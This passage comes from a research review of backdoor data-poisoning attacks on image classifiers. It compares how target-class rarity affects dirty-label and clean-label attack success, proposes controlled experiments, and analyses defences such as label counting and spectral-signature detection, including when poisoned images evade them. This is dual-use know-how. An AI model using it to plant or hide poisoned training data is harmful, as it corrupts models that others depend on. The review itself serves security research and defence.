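The base rate probably explains some of these increases. A model trained on 6,000 zeros and only 30 of every other digit may label many digits "0" even without a backdoor. Lin and colleagues report performance on clean images as AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate the classes. A model can have a high AUC and still choose the largest class too often, so the base rate can't be worked out from the AUC.

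If the faintest trigger, of size 0.8, doesn't make the label "0" less likely, the base rate on clean digits can't be much above 23% at an IR of 100 or 36% at an IR of 200. The increase from 14.3% to 36.0% for that trigger could therefore be mostly a rise in the base rate. The 100% ASR for a trigger of size 4 is much harder to explain this way, unless the pattern makes even a clean model classify digits as "0".

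### Common targets gaining is not the same as rare targets losing

Lin and colleagues blame majority bias, but their experiments can't separate it from another possible cause. The target class kept its 6,000 or so images throughout, while each other class fell from about 6,000 to as few as 30. This made the target relatively more common, but also left the model with far fewer examples of the digits the attacker wanted it to misread.

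A model trained on only 30 sevens has weaker evidence that a triggered seven is a seven, whatever the target is. In the federated-learning experiments by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, backdoors also weakened when honest users held more correctly labelled examples of the attacked inputs. The MNIST results could arise because the target is common, because the other digits are scarce, or both.

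We also can't infer what would have happened with a rare target by reversing the result. At an IR of 200, the 18 poisoned images in the first step experiment were 0.3% of the images labelled "0". If the attacker had chosen the rare label "7" instead, the same 18 images would have been about 38% of the images with that label. This higher share might or might not make up for the model's bias against the label.

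Lin and colleagues ran one experiment with a rare target, mainly to test their detector. They used CIFAR-10 with IRs from 2 to 200, poisoned 0.3% of the training images, and targeted either a small or medium-sized class. The dataset was presumably long-tailed, since the step version has no medium-sized classes. If so, at an IR of 200 the attacker would have had about 34 poisoned images, and the smallest class would have had 25 clean ones.

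They report only that they kept the ASR above 90% in every case. An attack with a rare target can therefore be strong, even with only a few dozen poisoned images. But because they made sure every attack passed this threshold, the experiment can't show whether the rare target was harder or easier to reach than a common one.

### Half-learned triggers

These results are compatible if the target's frequency matters mainly when the model has only partly learned the trigger. Most of Pang and colleagues' attacks worked more than 90% of the time, so the choice of target could make little difference. The large increases in Lin and colleagues' MNIST tests came from triggers that worked about half the time or less on balanced data. This fits the log-odds account, in which a common label's advantage matters most when the trigger is weak.

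The amount of poison is one reason why a trigger may be only partly learned. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) measured how the ASR changes with the poisoning rate on balanced CIFAR-10. ("Frequency" here refers to the coarse and fine patterns that make up an image, where the attack hides its trigger, not to how common a label is.) Three of the networks it tested show how sharp the change can be:

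| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | WideResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 84.9% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 72.3% | 0.4% | 96.9% |
| 0.4% | 200 | 85.1% | 1.6% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 500 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

For this trigger, a 10% poison rate is almost certainly too high to show a difference between rare and common targets. A comparison at 0.2% might show one with ResNet-18, but not with VGG-19, which had hardly begun to learn the backdoor.

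However, a model can learn a trigger well even when the poisoning rate is small. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a patch trigger succeeded almost every time with 0.3% poison. Other triggers can be too faint to work well even with 10% poison. "Scarce poison" and "plentiful poison" are therefore only rough names for the two cases.

Pang and colleagues tested a faint trigger with two targets. They varied how much of the generated pattern their own attack blends into each image, first with the largest class as the target (5,000 images before poisoning) and then with the fifth largest (about 880). The poisoning rate was presumably 10% throughout.

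| Weight of the trigger in the blended image | ASR, largest class as target | ASR, fifth-largest class as target |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 19.2% |
| 5% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 99.1% | 98.1% |

With the faintest trigger, the attack worked about twice as often when the target was the largest class as when it was the rare class. This advantage had disappeared by a trigger strength of 5%, although neither attack's success rate was near 100% yet. On images from large classes, which compete most strongly with the target label, the faintest trigger succeeded 38.4% of the time with the largest class as the target and 12.1% with the rare class.

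This is the most direct evidence for the reconciliation, because the target changed while the dataset stayed the same. The evidence is still thin, because the experiment tested only one class of each size and there is no sign of repeated runs. The base rate probably explains some of the 20-point gap, since these models misclassified about a quarter of clean images and would tend to give those images common labels. The smaller target class was medium-sized, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a truly rare one.

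Lin and colleagues also measured the ASR of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 after 20, 50 and 100 passes through the training data. After 20 passes the backdoor was still developing, and the ASR was between 82.9% and 86.7% at every IR from 1 to 200, with no clear trend. If a partly learned trigger always benefited from a common target, the ASR should have risen with the IR. But the uneven datasets are smaller, so each pass includes fewer updates to the model, which could have hidden this advantage.

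### The missing comparison

No published study seems to vary both the number of poisoned images and the frequency of the target class in a dirty-label attack. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) compares target classes of 150 to 1,500 images, but it uses a clean-label attack and a single poisoning rate of 10%.

The missing experiment would use one long-tailed dataset and two target classes, one large and one small. The attacker would add the trigger to the same images for both targets, all from other classes, and change only the assigned label. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, poisoning about 14 to 1,400 images should cover the range from a barely learned trigger to a reliable one, though the useful range depends on the network and the trigger. Each setting would need several training runs, and the base rate for each target would have to be measured on a clean model.

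If the model's bias towards common labels has the larger effect, the backdoor should have a higher ASR with the large target class at small poisoning budgets, and the gap should close as the ASR approaches 100%. If the poisoned share of the target class matters more, the small class should have the higher ASR at small budgets. Repeating the experiment with different objects in the large and small classes would show whether the result depends on class size or on the objects themselves.

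## What happens when the poisoned images must keep their true label?

A clean-label attack usually works much worse on a rare target than on a common one. Clean-label attacks often lost 35 to 80 points of attack success rate (ASR) by targeting a small class, on the same datasets where dirty-label attacks mostly lost nothing. The main reason is probably that a small class gives the attacker few images to poison, but its label is also rare, and the experiments don't cleanly separate the two effects.

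### Class size caps the budget

A clean-label attacker can poison at most the m images in the target class, and poisoning a share s of them gives r = s × m poisoned images.

For a dirty-label attack, the rare target's higher poison share offsets its lower frequency. A clean-label attacker who poisons the same share of every class loses that offset. In a dataset of N images,

P(trigger | t) × P(t) = s × (m / N) = r / N.

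The share s is now the same for every target, so the product falls in step with the label's frequency. Pang and colleagues poisoned 50% of the target class on their long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 80% on their long-tailed CIFAR-100, which leads to very different budgets:

| Target class | Images in the class | Poisoned images | Share of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest | 5,000 | 2,500 | 18% |
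| CIFAR-10, smallest | 100 | 50 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100, largest | 500 | 400 | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, smallest | 50 | 40 | 0.2% |

Their dirty-label attacks had about 1,400 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and nearly 2,000 on CIFAR-100, whatever the target.

Clean-label attacks have another handicap, whatever the size of the target class. The training set contains no trucks with the trigger that are labelled "bird", so the model is never trained on an image whose label matches the trigger but contradicts the rest of the picture.

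### Large, medium and small targets

Pang and colleagues tested two clean-label attacks. The label-consistent attack, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry introduced in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, distorts the chosen images to make their natural features harder to learn, then adds small checkerboards in the corners. The sinusoidal attack lays stripes over the whole image. The last three rows come from the supplement to the 2026 version.

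| Dataset and network | Attack | ASR, large target | ASR, medium target | ASR, small target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Label-consistent | 86.67% | 94.81% | 33.71% |
| | Sinusoidal | 90.81% | 84.60% | 41.43% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Label-consistent | 40.96% | 46.60% | 4.56% |
| | Sinusoidal | 95.54% | 92.18% | 90.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Label-consistent | 18.13% | 29.08% | 0.52% |
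| | Sinusoidal | 56.07% | 31.22% | 3.62% |
| ImageNet10-LT | Sinusoidal | 84.66% | 48.22% | 6.22% |

The small target has the lowest ASR in every row, and in six of the seven rows the gap is far too wide to be due to chance in training. Base rates probably explain a little of the gap, but are unlikely to explain gaps of 50 points.

The decline isn't steady, though. The label-consistent attack did better with medium targets than with large ones in all three of its rows, even though the medium classes supplied far fewer poisoned images (about 470 on average on CIFAR-10, against 1,700). This may be because a model learns a large class so well that it relies less on the trigger, or because the medium classes happen to be easier targets.

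On CIFAR-10, the label-consistent attack seems to fail quite suddenly as the target class shrinks. The three medium classes had an average ASR of 94.81%, so each must have reached at least 84%, including the smallest, which had about 285 poisoned images. The next four classes, with 50 to 184 poisoned images, averaged 33.71%. However, the supplement's regrouped results, which have errors elsewhere, imply an ASR of about 37% for the class with 285 poisoned images, so it isn't certain where the drop begins.

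The ViT was harder to attack than the ResNet-18, whatever the target. It had already been trained on ImageNet, so it could probably recognise the target class from a handful of examples without using the trigger. *Wicked Oddities* reports a similar difference on balanced CIFAR-10, where 500 striped images gave an ASR of 35.6% on a ViT and 60.5% on a ResNet-18.

Poisoning half of a small class also seems to reduce the model's accuracy on that class. With the sinusoidal attack on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on the four small classes averaged 57.6% when one of them was the target and about 62.1% when none of them was. If the poisoned class accounts for the whole difference, its accuracy dropped by about 18 points. The same calculation gives about 13 points for a medium target and 4 for a large one. This makes sense because poisoning half of the smallest class leaves only 50 images without stripes.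 With the label-consistent attack, the estimated losses were 8 points or less.

### Why one attack barely weakens on CIFAR-100

Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results to small classes having too few images for an effective clean-label attack. They didn't test this, and it doesn't fit the sinusoidal attack on CIFAR-100, where the ASR fell only from 95.54% to 90.10%. Each small CIFAR-100 class supplied 40 to 86 poisoned images, fewer than most of the small CIFAR-10 classes did, yet the ASR was more than twice as high.

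Several settings differed between the two datasets. On CIFAR-100 the stripes were twice as strong, and the attacker poisoned 80% of the class instead of 50%. The imbalance ratio was 10 instead of 50, so the model was less biased against rare labels. The other classes were also smaller, so the model had weaker evidence for an image's true label.

On CIFAR-100, the label-consistent attack had the same poison share, number of poisoned images and imbalance as the sinusoidal attack, but its ASR fell from 40.96% to 4.56%. The trigger is the obvious remaining difference, so the strong stripes probably kept the sinusoidal attack working. Pang and colleagues chose the stronger setting to make the attack succeed on this dataset. The ASR stayed above 90% for every group of targets, which is too high to show much effect of class size, as in most of their dirty-label tests.

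We therefore can't give a minimum number of poisoned images that a clean-label attack needs, since forty may be plenty for a conspicuous trigger but far too few for a faint one.

### Traffic signs

*Wicked Oddities* includes a separate test on GTSRB, a set of about 39,000 German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes of unequal size. The test applied the sinusoidal trigger, at the weaker of the two strengths above, to 10% of the images in each of four target classes. In one version the attacker picked these images at random, and in the other the attacker picked "hard" images, which look unlike the rest of their class.

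| Images in the target class | 1,500 | 900 | 300 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 150 | 90 | 30 | 15 |
| ASR, random images | 48.07% | 43.87% | 1.66% | 16.30% |
| ASR, hard images | 57.12% | 44.70% | 24.36% | 27.75% |

The two larger classes were much better targets than the two smaller ones, but the ASR didn't fall steadily with class size. With random images, the attack almost never worked on the class of 300. It worked about one time in six on the class of 150, which had half as many poisoned images. Neither the budget nor the rarity of the label can explain that reversal. The four classes are different signs, and some may be easier targets than others. Chance could also play a part.

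Harder images helped most where the attack was weakest. They added 23 points for the class of 300 and 11 for the class of 150, but only 9 and 1 for the two larger classes. The average gap between the two larger classes and the two smaller ones shrank from 37 points to 25. Most of this narrowing came from the class of 300, since the smallest class gained only slightly more than the largest.

The explanation in *Wicked Oddities* is that a model can't easily label a hard image from its natural features, so it relies more on the trigger. This also helps explain why dirty-label attacks are stronger, since a frog labelled "bird" is about as hard an example of a bird as an attacker could find. A small class gives the attacker fewer hard images to choose from, so choosing well can't fully make up for the class's size.

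### Too few poisoned images, or too rare a label?

These experiments poison a fixed share of the class, so smaller classes contain fewer poisoned images. A fair test would hold the number of poisoned images fixed. For example, the attacker could poison the same 50 images of one class each time while the tester deletes clean images to shrink the class from 5,000 to 100. Using a single class would also avoid comparing different kinds of object. Neither Pang and colleagues nor *Wicked Oddities* ran such a test.

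Other results in *Wicked Oddities* bear on the question indirectly. They show how the number of poisoned images within a single class affects the attack when the label's frequency stays the same. These results are for a ResNet-18 and randomly chosen images. The blended trigger is a faint cartoon laid over the photograph.

| Target class | Trigger | ASR, 5% of class poisoned | ASR, 10% | ASR, 20% |
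|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | Stripes | 50.28% | 60.54% | 78.45% |
| | Corner patch | 30.81% | 45.01% | 78.28% |
| | Blended | 28.94% | 37.55% | 44.26% |
| GTSRB, 1,500 images | Stripes | 47.63% | 48.07% | 48.67% |
| | Corner patch | 5.72% | 5.80% | 6.13% |
| | Blended | 36.35% | 41.54% | 48.91% |

On CIFAR-10, going from 250 to 1,000 poisoned images raised the ASR by between 15 and 47 points. On the traffic signs, however, the striped trigger worked about equally well with 75, 150 or 300 poisoned images. The drop from 150 poisoned images to 90 in the class-size test therefore shouldn't have mattered much, and the ASR fell by only four points. Nobody tested 30 or 15 poisoned images in the class of 1,500, and that comparison is needed to explain the collapse in the smaller classes.

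A test on photographs of faces also suggests that the poisoning budget matters. The target person had 322 training images, about three times the average in that set, so the label was fairly common even though the class was small. Poisoning a random 20% of the class (about 64 images) gave an ASR of 13.2%, and poisoning 50% (161 images) gave 29.3%. So a clean-label attack can be weak even when its target label isn't rare.

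An attack with a small budget can still be strong. *Wicked Oddities* also tested Narcissus, an attack that optimises its trigger, with 25 poisoned images on balanced CIFAR-10. The ASR, averaged over three attacks, was 56.2% with random images and 89.7% with hard ones. Optimised triggers can have high base rates, but the ASR was only 13.1% with easy images, so the base rate probably wasn't much higher than that. Even the smallest class in the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set could supply 50 images, twice as many as this attack used.

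We can also get close to a fixed-budget comparison by putting the two papers side by side. Both used stripes of the same strength on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

- In *Wicked Oddities*, 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 gave an ASR of 60.5%.
- In the long-tailed set, the three medium classes had about 470 poisoned images each on average, in classes of roughly 570 to 1,360, and the ASR averaged 84.6%.

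With a similar number of poisoned images, the smaller classes were better targets. We would expect this if the poison share matters, since it was 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. But the studies trained their models differently and used different target classes. The long-tailed set also had fewer images in most of the competing classes, which should make any attack easier. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a smaller class may help a clean-label attacker who has a fixed number of images to poison.

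Logit adjustment, the correction for class imbalance described earlier, offers a different kind of check because it changes how the model treats rare labels without changing the number of poisoned images. Pang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with it:

| Attack | Target | ASR without logit adjustment | ASR with logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | Large class | 90.81% | 90.47% |
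| | Medium class | 84.60% | 92.82% |
| | Small class | 41.43% | 72.84% |
| Label-consistent | Large class | 86.67% | 85.74% |
| | Medium class | 94.81% | 93.59% |
| | Small class | 33.71% | 31.17% |

For the sinusoidal attack, the gap between large and small target classes shrank from 49 points to 18. Each small class still had only 50 to 184 poisoned images, so the shortage of poisoned images can't fully explain the original gap. Some of it came from how ordinary training treats rare labels.

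The ASR rose most on triggered images from large classes (37 points), as the log-odds account predicts. But it also rose by 29 points on images from other small classes, where the adjustment should barely change the odds between two similarly rare labels. The adjustment can also make mistakes on rare labels count for more during training, which may have helped the model learn the stripes better.

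The adjustment did not help the label-consistent attack. With small targets, its ASR fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and from 4.56% to 1.52% on CIFAR-100. Perhaps the model had learned too little about the corner checkerboards from a few dozen images to form even a partly working backdoor that the adjustment could strengthen. If so, the bias against rare labels held back the striped trigger, while the label-consistent attack mainly lacked poisoned images. This reading is tentative because there is no sign that the runs were repeated.

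## Is it the frequency of the class or the class itself?

Clean-label attacks had a much lower ASR on rare target classes than on common ones, but the rare and common classes in those experiments also showed different objects. In balanced datasets, where all classes are the same size, the ASR of clean-label attacks can still vary by as much as 50 points between classes, so a gap between one rare class and one common class proves little about the effect of frequency.

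### Nine targets of equal size

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, tested nine target classes in CIFAR-100, where every class has 500 training images. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues behind BackdoorBench.) For each target class, they added a small patch trigger to 100 of its images (20%) and kept the labels.

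They chose the 100 images in two ways. The older method, "forgetting", picks the images that a model most often classifies correctly and then misclassifies during a trial training run. Their own method also selects for variety in the model's wrong labels. The class names below come from the dataset's standard numbering.

| Target class | ASR, forgetting | ASR, Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
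| 0 (apple) | 59.39% | 80.48% |
| 10 (bowl) | 85.40% | 91.68% |
| 20 (chair) | 59.40% | 73.48% |
| 30 (dolphin) | 72.94% | 75.83% |
| 40 (lamp) | 93.23% | 96.28% |
| 50 (mouse) | 82.30% | 89.46% |
| 60 (plain, as in grassland) | 38.78% | 46.57% |
| 70 (rose) | 81.96% | 79.51% |
| 80 (squirrel) | 88.46% | 89.10% |

With the newer method, the attack reached 96.28% on lamps and 46.57% on plains, although the two classes were the same size and had the same number of poisoned images. That gap of about 50 points is nearly as wide as the 53-point gap between large and small targets in the label-consistent attack on long-tailed CIFAR-10.

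Chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences between target classes. The two columns come from separately trained models, yet lamps are the best target and plains the worst in both. The correlation between the columns is 0.92, and still about 0.82 without plains. The two methods may pick many of the same images, though, so they aren't fully independent tests.

The standard deviation between classes in the right-hand column is about 15 points. If we picked two of these classes at random and called one "rare", we would typically see a gap of about 21 points even if frequency had no effect. This is a serious problem for the traffic-sign test in *Wicked Oddities*, which used one class of each size.

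Averaging over several classes reduces the influence of any one class. Pang and colleagues compared three large classes with four small ones on CIFAR-10. A rough calculation, using the spread between classes from another dataset and another attack, gives the gap between two such averages a standard deviation of about 11 points. The paper's clean-label gaps were 49 and 53 points, so the choice of classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

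The table also shows that testing only one target can mislead. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues target the first class, which is "apple" in CIFAR-100. Their method beat forgetting by 21 points on apples, but by an average of less than 7 points over all nine classes, and it did slightly worse than forgetting on roses.

### Older checks of the target label

Earlier papers often tried a few targets to show that an attack didn't depend on a lucky choice, and usually reported that the target mattered little. These results are now mostly of historical interest, and several come from attacks too strong to reveal much difference between targets.

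*Reflection Backdoor* (2020), whose trigger imitates a reflection, tried five traffic signs as targets and got ASRs between 88.0% and 91.8%. *BadRes* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tried five targets on each of four datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100, a set of food photographs and a sample of ImageNet) and found that the choice of target had little effect on any of them. On CIFAR-100, three of the targets gave ASRs of 95.7%, 96.0% and 96.6%.

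But the attacker in *BadRes* relabels 10% of the training data and rewires part of the network to amplify the trigger. On CIFAR-100, that adds about 5,000 poisoned images to a class of 500, so over 90% of the target label's images are poisoned whichever class the attacker picks. Success rates this close to 100% could hide even large differences between classes.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, left more room for differences. Their trigger changes a natural attribute of the image, such as giving a person a tall purple hairstyle, and they poisoned 80% of the target class without changing its labels. They tried four targets on each of two balanced datasets:

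| Dataset | Training images per class | ASR for the four targets |
|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, 20 people | 400 | 80.60%, 78.10%, 88.80%, 84.45% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 500 | 59.28%, 58.32%, 59.34%, 57.70% |

ASR differed by up to 11 points between the target faces, about as much as it did when the hairstyle changed and the target stayed fixed (74.1% to 86.6%). That is a moderate effect. The ImageNet classes differed by less than two points, which could easily be noise from the choice of test images. So a clean-label attack doesn't always depend strongly on its target, even when its ASR is far from 100%. But Zhu and colleagues tested only four targets per dataset, so they could have missed an unusual class like "plain".

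Targeted poisoning, an attack that uses no trigger, suggests that the individual image can matter more than the class. In the version studied in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), the attacker slightly alters training images of one class, say dogs, so that the trained model mistakes one particular photograph of a bird for a dog. Huang and colleagues call the bird the "target", but in backdoor terminology the target label would be "dog".

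One study tested all 100 pairings of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with five photographs per pairing and two training runs per photograph. Trucks were the least effective class to poison, while cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied for the most effective. It then used poisoned frog images against 20 photographs of airplanes, and success varied greatly among the photographs. The study concluded that success depends more on the specific photograph than on the pair of classes.

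This doesn't carry over directly to backdoors. A backdoor's ASR is an average over thousands of triggered images, which largely cancels out differences between individual test images but not between target classes. *MetaPoison* used only five photographs per pairing, so some of the apparent differences between classes may come from differences between photographs.

### Why classes of the same size might differ

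The best-supported explanation is that some classes are easier to learn from their natural features, so the model relies less on the trigger in a clean-label attack. Zhu and colleagues showed that these features are hard to remove. They distorted every training image in their ImageNet sample to make the features less useful, but even at the strongest setting, one network's accuracy on clean test images fell only from 86.0% to 76.7%.

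Photographs of plains mostly show a band of sky above a band of land, so a model can probably learn the class without relying on a patch in the corner. Mice and squirrels, which were both good targets, are easier to confuse with the other small mammals in CIFAR-100. This explanation is a guess based on the class names, since Wu and colleagues don't compare the ASR with the accuracy on each class.

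The same explanation may apply to the long-tailed results, where the label-consistent attack oddly did better on medium-sized classes than on large ones. Pang and colleagues made class size fall with class number, so in CIFAR-10's standard order, the large classes are airplanes, cars and birds, and the medium ones are cats, deer and dogs, which models often confuse with one another. Cats and deer were also among the most effective classes in *MetaPoison*. However, the striped trigger did worse on CIFAR-10's medium classes than on its large ones, so the pattern isn't consistent.

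Visual diversity could matter too. If a class contains many kinds of image, the model has to learn several different features for the same label, and the trigger could become another. A varied class also gives the attacker more unusual images to poison. Lamps fit this idea, but chairs vary just as much and were one of the weaker targets. Nobody seems to have measured diversity and ASR together.

The target's closeness to other classes is a third possible factor, since a trigger may not have to change the model's output as much if the model already gives the target label some probability. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) studied attacks on CIFAR-100 that send different groups of classes to different targets. Choosing the targets at random, instead of by their distance from the groups, lowered the ASR by 0.8 points with 20 targets and by 7.1 points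 with 100. The pairing therefore matters, but its effect is much smaller than the 50-point gap between lamps and plains.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) gives a reason to be careful with this explanation. It searched CIFAR-10 for the most useful images to poison, and when the target was "truck", more of these images were cars than any other class. But picking images at random in the same class proportions worked no better than ordinary random selection, so the benefit came from the individual images rather than the large number of cars.

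All this should matter less for dirty-label attacks, where most poisoned images don't show the target class, so we expect less variation between targets. However, there seems to be no table like the one for CIFAR-100 that covers dirty-label attacks with little poison.

### A test that isolates frequency

The simplest way to rule out differences between classes is to compare the same class when it is common and when it is rare. For example, a tester could build two versions of long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an IR of 50. In the first, "truck" has 5,000 images and "airplane" has 100. The second swaps these two sizes and leaves the other eight classes unchanged.

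The attacker puts the trigger on the same images from those eight classes in both datasets and relabels them "truck". The tester then measures the ASR on test images from those classes. The datasets also have the same size and the same competing classes, so any consistent difference in ASR must come from the number of clean trucks or, less plausibly, the number of airplanes.

Shrinking a class also makes it less varied and harder to learn. The test should leave those changes in, because they are part of how rarity could affect a backdoor. It should remove only the differences that the classes would have had at equal size.

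Testing one pair of classes isn't enough, because rarity might weaken a backdoor aimed at trucks but strengthen one aimed at cats. Each class should be tested as both the largest and the smallest. With ten classes, two sizes and five training runs each, this requires 100 models for each amount of poison. That is feasible, since Huang and colleagues trained 1,800 models just to check the stability of their method. Rotating every class through all ten sizes would take 500 models and show whether the effect changes gradually with class size.

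The number of poisoned images must stay fixed. In a dirty-label test on CIFAR-100 by Wu and colleagues, 25 randomly chosen images gave an ASR of 69.3% and 50 gave 80.8%. This suggests that 25 to 50 images is a useful range, because the ASR could still rise or fall. When they used their own selection method, 25 images gave only 27.6%. Since the choice of images can change the ASR this much, the attacker should poison the same images for both sizes of the class.

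Each setting also needs repeated runs. In one *MetaPoison* experiment, Huang and colleagues trained 300 models on the same 500 poisoned dog images, changing only the random seed, and the attack succeeded on about half of them. The ASR of a backdoor should vary less between runs, because it averages over many test images. Each run should also draw a new sample of clean images for the smallest class, since any 100 truck images may be unusually easy or hard to learn.

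### How close the published experiments come

No published experiment seems to meet all of these conditions. The table covers the main ones.

| Experiment | Compares a class with itself at different frequencies | Different classes take turns as rare and common | Fixed number of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, dirty-label | No | No | Yes |
| Pang and colleagues, clean-label | No | No | No |
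| *Wicked Oddities*, traffic signs | No | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues, MNIST, fixed count | Yes, but the target is never rare | No | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, MNIST, fixed rate | Yes, but the target is never rare | No | No |

Lin and colleagues come closest to meeting the first condition. Their target was always the digit 0, so differences between target classes can't explain why the ASR rose with the IR. But 0 was never rare, and they didn't test any other digit as the target.

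Experiments often make class 0 the default target or the largest class. *BadRes* and the experiments by Wu and colleagues use it as the default target, and it is always the largest class in the long-tailed sets of Pang and colleagues. This convention makes papers easier to compare, but it also ties frequency to particular objects. In a long-tailed CIFAR-10 built this way, "airplane" is always the most common label and "truck" the rarest. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds wouldn't separate the effect of frequency from that of the class, because the classes would have the same frequency ranking in every run.

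Finding no difference between a rare and a common target is also hard to interpret. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on models that locate objects in images, compared three target labels. "Person", with 12,608 labelled objects, gave an ASR of 84.7%, and "motorbike", with 653, gave 85.3%. *DETOUR* attributes the small difference to the imbalance in object counts, but a gap of 0.6 points between different classes is no evidence of that. Frequency may have had almost no effect, or motorbikes may be a naturally easier target, which made up for their rarity.

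## Is a rare target easier to find in the training data?

Mislabelled poisoned images are easier to find by counting labels or looking through the pictures when the target class is rare. But detectors that search each class for a small group of odd images can fail, because the poisoned images may be the larger group in a rare class. Only one published experiment seems to have run a training-data detector on a backdoor with a rare target, and the detector worked about as well as it did with a common target.

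### Counting labels

A dirty-label attack adds images to the target class, so a defender who knows how many to expect can look for a surplus. Suppose a class normally has 100 images per batch and the latest batch has 145. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, which is 10 here. The surplus of 45 is 4.5 standard deviations, far more than chance would usually produce. In a class that normally has 5,000 images per batch, the standard deviation is about 71, so the same surplus is only 0.6 standard deviations.

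The advantage depends on the number of poisoned images. In the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set with an imbalance ratio of 50, 14 poisoned images would raise the smallest class's count by only 1.4 standard deviations, which is easy to miss. With 140 images, the surplus would be about 14 standard deviations for the smallest class and 1.3 for the largest. With 1,400 images, the surplus would be obvious in either class.

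These figures assume the defender knows the expected counts exactly. If the estimates could be wrong by 20%, 145 examples would still look suspicious in a class expected to have 100, but 45 extra examples would be within the margin of error for a class expected to have 5,000. Without earlier data, the defender can't tell whether a class grew from 100 to 145 examples or always had 145. Rare labels can also become more common for innocent reasons, for example when a driving dataset adds a city with more strollers.

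Counting labels doesn't help against clean-label attacks, which leave every label's count unchanged.

### Looking through the images

A person can look at every image in a small class. If 45 poisoned images are added to a class of 100, almost a third of the resulting 145 images are poisoned. Few people would check all 5,045 images in a class that started with 5,000. A random sample of 100 images should contain about 31 poisoned ones if it comes from the small class, but only about one if it comes from the large class, with a 41% chance of containing none.

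Manual review works best when the wrong labels are obvious, as with a frog labelled "bird". A reviewer may find it much harder to spot a mislabelled image of a rare snake species. In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so the reviewer has to notice the trigger.

### Detectors that expect the poison to be a minority

Two well-known detectors from 2018 search each class for a group of images that the network processes differently from the rest. Both use the network's internal representation of each image, the list of numbers that one of its last layers computes before the network chooses a label.

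Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all the images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
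5. Remove the images with the highest scores from every class, then train a new network on the rest. The number removed per class is 1.5 times the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned images.

Training should amplify the trigger in the network's representations, because the trigger predicts the target label so well. The poisoned images should therefore lie far from the clean ones along the direction of greatest variation. On balanced CIFAR-10, the method often removed all the poisoned images, even when there were as few as 250. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

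Tran and colleagues also proved that the method should work if ε, the poisoned share of the class, is below one half and the averages of the clean and poisoned examples are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. Here σ is an upper limit on how widely each group spreads in any direction. The table applies this formula to the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so the comparison between columns matters more than the exact values.

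| Poisoned images | Poison share, largest class | Separation that guarantees detection | Poison share, smallest class | Separation that guarantees detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3% | 46σ | 12% | 7σ |
| 140 | 2.8% | 15σ | 59% | No guarantee |
| 1,400 | 24% | 5σ | 94% | No guarantee |

The rare target is much easier to detect with 14 poisoned images, but with 140, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones and the theorem no longer applies.

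A simplified calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose all the clean images are at one point along the chosen direction and all the poisoned ones are at another, a distance d away. If the poison share is s, the average lies s × d from the clean images and (1 − s) × d from the poisoned ones. The scores are then

clean: s²d², and poisoned: (1 − s)²d².

Poisoned images have higher scores than clean ones when the poison share is below one half, and the order reverses above that. At a poison share of 94%, a clean image's score is about 240 times as high as a poisoned one's.

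When 140 images in the smallest class are poisoned, about 99 are clean. The method removes 210 images from each class, so in this simplified case it deletes all the clean images and then 111 of the poisoned ones, leaving 29 images that are all poisoned. It also deletes the entire next-smallest class, which has only about 150 images and no poison. The result would probably be less extreme in practice, because the clean and poisoned groups overlap and, when 59% of the class is poisoned, clean images score only about twice as high as poisoned ones.

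A poison share below one half isn't enough by itself to make the poisoned images detectable. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which proposes a clean-label attack, tested spectral signatures on target classes with 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. It reports that the method found no poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested, even though it was given the class to examine. The poisoned and clean images were hardly separated in the network's representation, which makes sense because the poisoned images looked like ordinary members of the class.

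### Clusters of the wrong size

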